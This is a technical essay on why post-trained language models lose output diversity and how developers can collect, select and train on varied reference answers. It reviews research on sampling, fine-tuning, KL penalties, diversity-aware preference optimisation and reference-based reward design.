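The same is true when the author is a model. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) compared human and GPT-3.5 answers to the same programming questions. They measured each answer's type-token ratio, which reflects how varied its vocabulary is. The standard deviation of this ratio across answers was 24.2 for humans and 8.1 for GPT-3.5. It was 8.2 when GPT-3.5 rewrote the human answers while keeping their meaning. A developer who has a model polish human references may therefore lose most of the variety those references were collected for. The gap was much smaller on general questions (20.5 for humans, 18.4 for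 rewrites and 16.1 for GPT-3.5's own answers). Type-token ratios also fall as texts get longer, so some of the human spread may come from differences in length.

Fine-tuning on answers from few sources also seems to make a model's answers less diverse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how far apart 16 answers to the same prompt were in meaning. Fine-tuning on answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity, while the version fine-tuned on data from more sources had lost 38%. But this second version started from the first one's fine-tuned checkpoint, and its data also left out reasoning traces and added tool use, so the number of sources may not explain the whole difference. Its advantage also didn't last through DPO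 and reinforcement learning, after which the two versions retained 38% and 34% of the original diversity.

### The case for a uniform style

Li and colleagues argue for consistent reference answers. In their experiments, a Code Llama model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers solved 31.0% of coding problems at the first attempt, compared with 26.6% for one fine-tuned on human answers, although GPT-4 rated the two sets of training answers about equally good. On general questions, a Llama 3 model trained on GPT-3.5's answers won 5.7% of comparisons with GPT-4, compared with 1.9% for one trained on human answers.

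These tests score each answer separately, so they don't penalise a model for always using the same good style. A language model also judged the general comparisons, and it may favour prose that resembles its own. The coding result is harder to dismiss, since a program either passes its tests or fails. It seems sensible to keep references uniform where users want one standard form, as with code, and varied for stories, advice and explanations.

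### How alike different models' answers are

The easiest way to get several answers to a prompt is to ask several models, but their answers vary less than one might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested 25 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each of these requests 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers then compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

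When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

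Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities were not compared with a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but the revised version of their paper presents this figure only as a guide to the scale. Any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that answers to the same request with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of such pairs above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, though less than the raw figures suggest. Neither study includes human answers for comparison.

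Counting ideas avoids the problem of interpreting embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 50 metaphors each about time, and another model labelled what each answer compared time to. About 80% of the answers used a river. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% did, so four answers drawn at random from this group would all use a river about half the time. Anyone who built a reference set by sampling these models would therefore collect many river metaphors, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects tested, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus.

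The models did produce other comparisons, including a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. Of the 37 with distinct labels, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. This suggests that asking one model for several answers at once is a better way to collect candidates.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this approach on values. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four answers to everyday chatbot requests. The answers differed along two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely in every country. The 21 models tested varied less, and their English answers matched only 41% of the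 human preferences.

Candidates are usually collected by sampling a model four times independently. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. When Zhang and colleagues instead told the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single output, the shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Independent samples tend to repeat the model's default, but a model writing four answers in a row can take the earlier ones into account. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

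They also compared the candidates as training data by fine-tuning Llama models to favour each of the four values in turn, using a judge model's choices among the candidates. With independently sampled candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With candidates that a single Llama model had generated together, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, which may have inflated the win rates somewhat, but this applies to every method compared.

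The researchers used this sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 annotators from the five countries. At the start of each conversation, the annotator chose among three answers that a model had generated together and one default Llama answer. The dataset is less useful as a source of reference answers, because the candidates differ in values but may share one model's phrasing. A developer could more easily borrow the sampling method and ask for four answers with different openings, structures and voices, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it works as well for style.

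Rewording the request for a single answer helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet with startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Questions with one correct answer need reference answers that say the same thing in different ways. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) starts with the original answer and has a model write variants one at a time, showing it all the earlier ones each time. A separate step then checks the variants.

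### Human writing and edited drafts

Reference answers written by people avoid a model's habits, but answers submitted as human work may come from a model. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts from a crowdsourcing service, intending to use them as a human baseline, but did not do so because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A developer who commissions reference answers needs writers whose work they can check, and has to pay them accordingly.

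Some existing collections contain several human answers per prompt. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post an idea and others reply with stories, which readers vote on. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) used these stories as training data and the votes as a measure of quality. Stories posted before chatbots became popular are also less likely to be AI-written. But a single forum has its own conventions, and few such collections exist for other kinds of request.

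Published prose is plentiful, but little of it was written in response to a prompt. A developer could write a prompt to fit each passage, but each prompt would then have only one answer. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by further training the pretrained model on a varied corpus of creative writing before any reinforcement learning, because this training doesn't need prompts.

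Having people edit a model's drafts is another way to get human wording. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers agreed on the main faults, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. None of the three models wrote better than the others. Experts mostly preferred paragraphs edited by other experts to paragraphs edited automatically. Edited drafts should therefore contain fewer stock phrases. But an editor who repairs sentences usually keeps the draft's structure, so four edits of one draft would vary much less than four answers written from scratch.

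### Selecting the answers that add variety

Suppose a developer has collected twenty candidates for a prompt and wants to keep four. A simple rule is to discard the bad ones first, then keep those that add most to the average distance between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, give suitable formulas, which they use as part of a reward for a model that rewrites solutions to mathematics problems. The distance between two answers with embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ is

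$$d(i,j) = \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

The diversity $D(S)$ of a set $S$ is the mean of this distance over all pairs. An answer's contribution is the amount by which diversity falls without it:

$$\Delta_k = D(S) - D(S \setminus \{k\})$$

Suppose three of four answers are near-copies at a distance of 0.05 from one another, and the fourth is 0.40 from each of them. Three of the six pairs have a distance of 0.05 and three have 0.40, so the mean is 0.225. Removing the fourth answer would lower the mean to 0.05, so that answer contributes +0.175. Removing one near-copy would raise the mean to 0.283, so each near-copy contributes −0.058. Under the rule, the developer therefore discards a near-copy, preferably the worst written, and repeats the calculation until the set has the intended size.

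The developer must fix the number of reference answers in advance. In the example, discarding a second near-copy raises the mean again, to 0.40, so a developer who maximised the mean would end up with two answers. Wang and colleagues count negative contributions as zero. This suits a reward, but a selection rule should keep the negative values because they show which answers are most redundant.

Checking quality first prevents a poor answer from being chosen because it is different. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a model trained on rewrites averaged 21.1 on mathematics benchmarks when only correct rewrites could earn the diversity reward, and 19.5 when correctness was one part of a blended score. The test used a small model and put the formulas to a different use, so it supports checking quality first only indirectly.

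Choosing the set with the highest mean distance can also favour two pairs of near-copies over four distinct answers. If the answers are 0.05 apart within each pair and 0.40 apart between pairs, the mean distance is 0.283. Four answers that are all 0.25 apart have a lower mean, although no two are alike. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* instead uses the volume spanned by the embeddings, computed from the determinant of their similarity matrix. With cosine similarities, the determinant is 0.03 for the two pairs and 0.31 for the evenly spread set. The Vendi Score, which Karouzos and colleagues use, estimates the effective number of different answers in a set. It is 2.4 for the two pairs and 2.9 for the evenly spread set. Either measure seems better than the mean for choosing references.

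### Where selection goes wrong

Ordinary embeddings respond only weakly to style, so three explanations of compound interest in very different voices could look like near-copies if they all use the same savings account. The distance of 0.40 in the example is also suspicious, because it corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.20. With the embedding model in the *Artificial Hivemind* studies, unrelated prompts have about that similarity, so the fourth answer is probably off-topic. Different ideas on the same subject would be about 0.15 apart. At that distance, the fourth answer would contribute only 0.05, and an irrelevant answer would easily contribute more.

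Measuring style separately from content helps. Li and colleagues describe an answer's style by features such as its function words, sentence length, punctuation and layout. They look for answers with similar features, but a developer could use the same features to find dissimilar ones. A measure of wording alone can miss an idea repeated in new words. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on story prompts, one fine-tuned version of Olmo scored higher than the pretrained model for variety of word sequences (0.80 against 0.23) but lower for average difference in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). Chung and colleagues used separate measures of content and style, and training with both worked best, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*.

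Some outliers are simply bad, but automatic quality checks are least reliable on the unusual but good answers that a diverse set needs. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models and judge models agreed less with the average rating when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of that drop is statistical, since correlations usually shrink when scores are close together. However, an unusual but good answer is also likely to divide people, and a reward model with a typicality bias may score it too low. It is safer to use the automatic check only for clear failures, such as ignoring the question, and have a person read the remaining outliers.

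References can also contain the expressions that a developer wants to suppress. Any answer written by a model may contain them, including text mislabelled as human, and OpenAI's goblins spread partly through recycled model outputs. The frequency counts used to build a banlist work just as well for checking a reference set. If "underscore" appears much more often in the set than in human writing, training on the set will teach the model to overuse the word again.

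Curators who share one taste will choose similar answers even from a varied pool. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 people often split almost evenly over which of two answers was better, but the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed on what was wrong with model prose. A developer could therefore apply one shared list of faults to every candidate, then let each curator choose a different reference for the prompt. If the curators instead voted on all four references, the majority's taste would determine every choice.

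### How many references a prompt needs

The best available evidence suggests using about four answers per prompt. The Decoder reports that Chung and colleagues got significantly better variety with that number. With too few answers per prompt, their method lowered the quality of the writing, although better examples or a small change to the training objective fixed this. Their method gives more weight to answers that are further from the others. If there are only two answers, each is equally far from the other, so neither gets more weight. These results come from short stories and one family of training methods, so other tasks may need a different number.

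Four references can't show every good style of answer to a prompt. If 10% of good answers use a certain style, a random set of four has only a 34% chance of including it. Across 1,000 prompts, about 400 of the 4,000 references would use it, which may be enough for a policy to learn it by imitation. It is therefore probably better to collect four answers to each of many prompts than forty answers to each of a few. A missing style matters more when the references are used for scoring, because the policy's answer is then compared only with the references for its own prompt.

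Human-written references are expensive at any useful scale. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour to choose among answers. If writers earned the same and took half an hour per answer, 4,000 references would cost between $56,000 and $180,000, not including the cost of checking them. Model-written candidates cost far less, so a developer might use them for most prompts and pay writers only for stories and personal advice, where a shared style is easiest to notice.

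## Training a model to imitate or prefer diverse reference answers

Once a developer has a varied set of reference answers, the simplest way to use it is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each answer token by token. A prompt with four references appears in the training data four times, each time with a different answer. With $n$ references $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the average loss for a prompt is

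$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i|x)$$

The loss on a reference answer grows without limit as the policy's probability for it approaches zero, so giving high probability to three of four references can't make up for giving almost none to the fourth. If three of them explain compound interest in plain prose and the fourth uses a dialogue, the loss is lowest when the policy writes a dialogue a quarter of the time.

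### Two directions of KL divergence

Minimising this loss has the same effect as minimising the forward KL divergence, which averages, over the references, the log ratio of an answer's probability among the references to its probability under the policy. The usual penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own answers instead.

The difference matters when a policy starts to lose a style. Suppose half of the references are plain explanations and half are dialogues, and the starting model produces both equally often. The table compares this even split with policies that write fewer and fewer dialogues.

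| Plain prose | Dialogue | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL keeps growing because half of the references are still dialogues, and the policy gives them less and less probability. Reverse KL levels off at 0.69 because the policy writes so few dialogues that they hardly affect the average. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a policy that drops dialogues altogether reduces its reward by only 0.035.

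Now suppose that plain answers earn 0.2 more reward than dialogues, the same gap as in the earlier example of two phrasings. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best policy writes dialogues 1.8% of the time under a reverse KL penalty and 11% of the time under a forward KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.01, dialogues all but disappear under reverse KL and fall to 2.4% under forward KL. The share of the less rewarded style shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL, rather than exponentially as it does under reverse KL. It still shrinks a lot, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that forward KL does not reliably prevent collapse.

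### The five-style SQL experiment

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared the two penalties on a model they built to answer questions in SQL, a database language, in five styles, each recognisable from how the answer began. They trained it with reinforcement learning and sampled 32 answers to each question. The model used all five styles before this training, but after GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most of its answers were in a single style. Forward KL largely prevented this loss of variety.

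This experiment used a verifiable reward, based on whether the query was correct, so raters' taste can't have caused the loss of styles. Li and colleagues blame reverse KL, which they say forces the policy towards a single solution. But at the optimum, reverse KL keeps equally rewarded styles in their original proportions. Some styles may have produced correct queries more often, or the most common style may have reinforced itself during training, as in Sinha and colleagues' grid world. Either way, the usual reverse KL penalty didn't preserve styles that the model had already learned.

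Their version of forward KL is closely related to fine-tuning on reference answers. Before training a Llama model, they sampled eight of its answers to each of 8,958 questions and set aside the 2,248 questions that the model got right at least six times. During reinforcement learning, the policy kept imitating the starting model's correct answers to these questions. On the other questions, it learned from the reward alone, without any KL penalty. Their method differs from ordinary GRPO in more than the direction of the divergence, so the other differences may account for part of the benefit.

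Their main results are less one-sided. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct, which tends to fall when a model loses alternative solutions. On the benchmark used for training, the starting model scored 75.0%, and the trained models scored 71.6% with forward KL, 71.8% with reverse KL and 67.7% with no penalty. On a second SQL benchmark, which covers other databases, forward KL scored 85.7%, while reverse KL and no penalty both scored 80.6%. Essays have no equivalent of a correct query, so it isn't clear how far these results carry over to RLHF.

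### How closely a model copies the variety of its data

In theory, fine-tuning on more varied references should produce a more varied model. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic short stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. The models' stories covered a wider range of topics when the training stories did, and the same was true of the narrators' personas. The experiment did not vary prose style, but it is the most direct evidence that the variety of the references affects the variety of the output.

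They also found that fine-tuning on more examples from a standard instruction dataset made models less diverse. A larger set of references may therefore reduce diversity if the answers are all alike.

Chung and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on stories from r/WritingPrompts produced more varied writing than commercial chatbots did, but less varied writing than the human stories used for training.

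Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, a blog post from May, makes a stronger objection. Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 185,000 web texts and compared their output with 2,000 held-out human texts. One of the measures was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of embeddings:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

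Here $x$ and $x'$ are model texts, $y$ and $y'$ are human texts, and $k$ is the similarity of two embeddings. If the model's texts resemble one another more than they resemble human writing, the first term is large and the last is small, so the discrepancy is high. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. A second measure, the judge score, is twice the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini picks the model's text over a human's, so a score of 1 means the judge picks each equally often.

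Part of the mismatch depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens. The table shows the share of texts with each of two kinds of fault.

| Text | Three sentences in a row start with the same word | Contains non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
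| Fine-tuned, temperature 1 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

At a temperature of 1, the fine-tuned model started sentences about as repetitively as people do, so it had learned that aspect of the data well. But it also inserted stray characters into more than a third of its texts. Lowering the temperature removes most of them but brings back the repetition. The stray characters may be a side effect of forward KL, which penalizes a policy heavily for giving a good continuation almost no probability, but only mildly for giving many bad ones a little.

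Rosmine's alternative, Distribution Fine Tuning, is meant to train on the distribution of outputs as a whole instead of one example at a time. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it cut the discrepancy from 0.037 to 0.018 and raised the judge score from 0.49 to 0.80. The comparison favours ordinary fine-tuning, because Rosmine took ordinary fine-tuning's best value on each measure from any of its settings. But the method hardly changed the distance between the model's and humans' word frequencies, which is the measure most closely related to over-used expressions. That distance fell from 0.0039 to 0.0036 in the largest model and rose slightly in the smallest.

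These results are the unreviewed work of one author, who offers the method as a service and has not disclosed the algorithm. They don't measure within-prompt diversity, since each prompt had only one human text. The models had also been through post-training before Rosmine fine-tuned them, which may explain some of the mismatch. The post gives stronger evidence that ordinary fine-tuning falls short than that this method solves the problem.

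### Preferring uncommon answers that are also good

Preference methods can favour answers that are both good and unusual, whereas fine-tuning treats every reference as equally worth copying. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which changes the answers that DPO compares. DivPO samples a pool of answers from the model and scores them with a reward model. It then uses a threshold $\rho$ to form a top group, whose scores are within $\rho$ per cent of the score range from the highest score, and a bottom group, whose scores are equally close to the lowest. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the chosen answer, and the most typical answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

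Suppose six story openings score 10, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2, and $\rho$ is 25%. The scores span 8 points, and 25% of that is 2, so the top group contains the openings within 2 points of the best (10, 9 and 8) and the bottom group contains those within 2 points of the worst (4, 3 and 2). Ordinary DPO would usually pair the 10 with the 2. If the 8 is the least typical of the top three for the model, DivPO uses it as the preferred answer, even though the 10 scores higher. It rejects the most typical opening in the bottom group. When $\rho$ is 0, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO, and raising $\rho$ trades some reward for more variety.

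Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual an answer is: its probability under the model, how often its words occur in the rest of the group, and a judge model's rating. In their first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a person's name, city and occupation 10,000 times. The original model named more than 10% of these people "Astrid". After DPO with fresh pairs sampled throughout training, on average only 8.5% of the names, cities and occupations were distinct. With DivPO the figure was 54.1%, and the reward model scored both methods' outputs about equally. The paper describes this as 45.6% more diversity, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, which is a more than sixfold increase. This was an easy case because training and testing both used the same single prompt.

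In the second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list, for a total of 16 stories per title.

| Source of the word lists | Different words in 16 stories | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.161 |
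| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

The advantage is much smaller in whole stories. At 30%, DivPO's stories used 15% more distinct words than DPO's, and their reward was 2% lower. The original model wrote the prose in every case, so these figures show that DivPO varied the subject matter but don't measure whether it can vary a model's style.

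Selecting for difference can also change an answer's length. A text's total probability falls with every token, so long answers look unusual unless the developer corrects for length. Many vocabulary measures, by contrast, favour short answers. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) therefore balances length as well as quality when selecting pairs. Training on only 3,000 pairs made Llama and OLMo models more diverse with little or no loss of quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports similar side effects in training that encourages unusual answers. One method made a model terse, while another lengthened its answers and doubled its use of lists.

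### Giving unusual references more weight

DivPO learns from the model's own samples, so it can only make more common what the model already writes. Chung and colleagues used human stories, which can contain styles that the model would seldom produce. They kept every pair of a better-voted and a worse-voted story and multiplied each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = \delta_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

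The weight $\delta_w$ depends on the winning story's average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. The distances are rescaled so that the smallest weight is 0 and the weights add up to the number of stories. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.45 could get weights of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A win by the most unusual story would then count six times as much in training as a win by either of the middle two, and a win by the most typical story would not count at all.

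That zero probably explains why quality dropped with only four stories per prompt, since a larger share of the winning stories then had no weight. The two remedies, a minimum weight of 0.1 and using only the highest-voted stories as winners, reduced diversity somewhat but still left the model more varied than DPO or DivPO did.

The researchers measured variety of content with an ordinary embedding model and variety of style with one built to recognise whether the same person wrote two texts. On 1,000 test prompts with four stories each, the best Llama model came close to the human stories in variety of content and fell slightly short in variety of style. Its predicted votes were only slightly below those of GPT-4o. Most of the weighted versions lost little or no quality compared with ordinary DPO.

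Some of the weighted model's variety may come from ignoring the prompt. One prompt began, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new or reluctant king who doubts himself. The weighted model wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who learns while diving that the family hunts marine spirits. The summaries of the last two stories don't mention a ruler.

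Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They rated the weighted model more diverse than GPT-4o in every comparison. They rated it more diverse than DPO in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%, but they seldom agreed with one another on these ratings (an agreement score of 0.12, where 1 is perfect). They preferred the weighted model's best story 50% of the time and DPO's 34% of the time, but the difference was not significant. They read summaries instead of full stories, so their judgements cover plot and not style.

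On the same data, DivPO gave less variety than the weighting method but usually slightly higher quality. DivPO uses a small part of each pool and discards the rest, which wastes much more work when people write the answers than when a model does. Weighting therefore seems the better choice for a limited set of human references.

### Annotations that preserve the variety of pretraining

Pretraining data contains far more styles than any curated set can. Springer and colleagues try to preserve that variety during fine-tuning by separating the choice of what to write about from the writing itself. Another model adds short tags to each pretraining passage, such as its topic, location and characters, and the new model learns to predict the tags and then the text. Each fine-tuning example contains a prompt, tags and an answer, but the tags don't count towards the loss. The model therefore learns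 how to answer given the tags, with almost no direct pressure to change which tags it generates. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

The researchers trained models of three sizes and had them write stories that began "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, imagery and five other features, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the labels are more varied. The largest pretrained model, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, while fine-tuning with annotations scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. Annotations closed 73% of the gap in the smallest model and 56% in the middle one.

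The method had little effect on ability. The largest annotated model averaged 62.3% on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, against 62.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and scored one point higher on school mathematics. A much bigger drawback is that the method depends on pretraining with tags. Adding tags only during fine-tuning gave the middle-sized model a score of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who starts from someone else's model would therefore get less than half the benefit.

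The tags describe content and deliberately leave out surface form, so two stories set in different cities could still share the same stock phrases. Tags for voice, structure or type of opening might extend the method to style, but the study didn't test them.

### Whether the variety survives reinforcement learning

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which could undo the diversity gained this way. The main experiments by Lanchantin, Chung, Springer and Rosmine stop before that step. Chung and colleagues tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in pilot runs, but could not get it to work on their stories.

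In theory, dialogues keep their share of the model's answers during RLHF if the reward model scores them as highly as plain prose. Training with a reward model that favours familiar text would remove much of what the model had learned from the references.

The evidence so far mostly supports this concern. The five-style SQL model lost most of its styles during reinforcement learning, even though the reward didn't judge style. In Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Olmo models, the version fine-tuned on more sources had also lost most of its advantage by the end of training. A version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept about 100% of its diversity on story prompts, but its stories won only about half of their quality comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reward for creative writing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may therefore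 leave the diversity of a model's stories unchanged, while training on human preferences for stories is much more likely to reduce it.

Methods designed to preserve diversity can also fail to keep the patterns that readers notice varied. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories. Both became less varied even in models trained with such methods, and a preliminary diagnosis suggests that training had amplified hidden preferences in the data.

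Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, ran one of the few tests that continue into reinforcement learning. They taught a model to mark certain passages and write them more freely, as a pretrained model would. Human annotators rated its stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of cases. GRPO then raised its scores on two mathematics tests by about 4 and 5 points more than it raised the ordinary model's. This suggests that a varied model can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning, but the mathematics scores don't show whether its stories stayed varied after GRPO.

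One way to avoid the problem is to train on the diverse answers last. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a Llama model that had already been through preference training, and DivPO still made its answers much more varied. But they tested only creative tasks, so their results don't show whether the model kept its other skills. If reinforcement learning has to come last, it can include diversity among its aims, as in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*.

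A third option is to keep using the references during reinforcement learning, as Li and colleagues did with the starting model's own correct answers. A developer could use a curated, varied set instead, though nobody appears to have tested this on prose. The developer would need to choose the amount of imitation carefully. In a variant of Li and colleagues' method that used a symmetric divergence related to KL divergence, imitating answers to every question raised the share of questions solved within 16 attempts from 72.4% to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model. But the share solved when the model always chose the most probable token fell from 62.8% to 57.4%, below ordinary GRPO.

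## Scoring answers by their similarity to references

Fine-tuning on reference answers teaches a model to reproduce them. Developers can also use references during reinforcement learning, where the policy writes its own answers and is rewarded for how similar each one is to a reference. Reinforcement learning often makes a policy's answers less varied, and a varied set of references might prevent this. Whether it does depends on how the reward measures similarity and, when a prompt has several references, how it combines the scores.

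### Measuring the match

Measuring word overlap takes the least compute. BLEU gives the share of an answer's word sequences, from one to four words long, that also appear in the reference. A good answer that uses different words from the reference therefore gets a low score. Adding "not" to a long sentence changes few of its word sequences, so a wrong answer can still score high.

Embedding similarity gives paraphrases of the reference a high score, but it depends only weakly on style. A policy that answers in plain prose when the reference is a dialogue may therefore lose almost no reward.

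Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, score content and style separately, using rules that a program can check. In their method, RLVRR, a language model first lists the key points that an answer should cover, then picks short keywords for each point from the reference. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the policy's answer. The content score is

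$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_i \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K_i^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_i^m|,\, |K_y^m|)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of key points, $K_i^m$ lists the keywords for point $m$ in reference $i$, and $K_y^m$ lists those in the answer. Both lists keep word order and repeats. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both lists in the same order. If the reference mentions "principal", "rate" and "year", an answer that mentions them in that order scores 1. An answer that puts "rate" first scores 2/3, and one that keeps the order but uses "rate" three times scores 3/5.

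When the researchers counted only the share of keywords present, without deducting for repeats and disorder, the policy wrote very long answers to fit the keywords in, and its average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

To score style, a language model reads the reference and writes three to six short Python tests for features such as length, headings, lists and number of paragraphs. Each test has a weight, and the style score is the total weight of the tests that the answer passes. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

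The table shows results for a pretrained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The score is the average of five instruction-following benchmarks, and every reinforcement learning run used 10,000 prompts.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 references | 26.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU | 23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 28.8 |
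| RLVRR | 31.1 |
| RLVRR without the style tests | 28.3 |
| RLVRR with one reference per prompt | 30.7 |

RLVRR is therefore a good way to get more out of a small set of references. It also adds little computation. Compared with a random reward, it lengthened each training step by 0.7%, while the reward model lengthened it by 8.3%.

It is much less clear that RLVRR protects stylistic variety. Its tests mostly check layout, so an answer full of stock phrases can pass all of them. GPT-4o-mini wrote all three references for each prompt. The style tests for each prompt were probably based on only one of them, since the published cost breakdown lists 30,000 keyword extractions for the 10,000 prompts but only 10,000 sets of style tests.

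Jiang and colleagues also sampled five answers to each benchmark prompt and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied answers. The score was 24.0 for RLVRR, 23.9 for ordinary training with a reward model and 23.7 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. They conclude that RLVRR does not sacrifice diversity, which is fair compared with reward-model training. They also say that it makes answers more diverse than other rewards do, but the comparison with the reward model doesn't support that.

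### Beating the reference

A reference can also serve as an opponent. In *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a judge model compares the policy's answer with a reference, and the answer earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Judge models tend to favour whichever text comes first, so *Writing-RL* always puts the reference first to make winning harder.

An answer can beat the reference without resembling it, so the policy does not have to copy the reference's wording. But this also means that the reference's style has no direct effect on the reward. If the judge favours one style, the policy can use that style to win whether the reference is a plain explanation, a dialogue or a worked example.

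Comparing answers measures quality better than asking a judge to grade each answer on its own. Lei and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned for writing, that scored 83.71 on the WritingBench test. Training with separate grades raised the score to 84.50, while training with comparisons instead raised it to 86.98.

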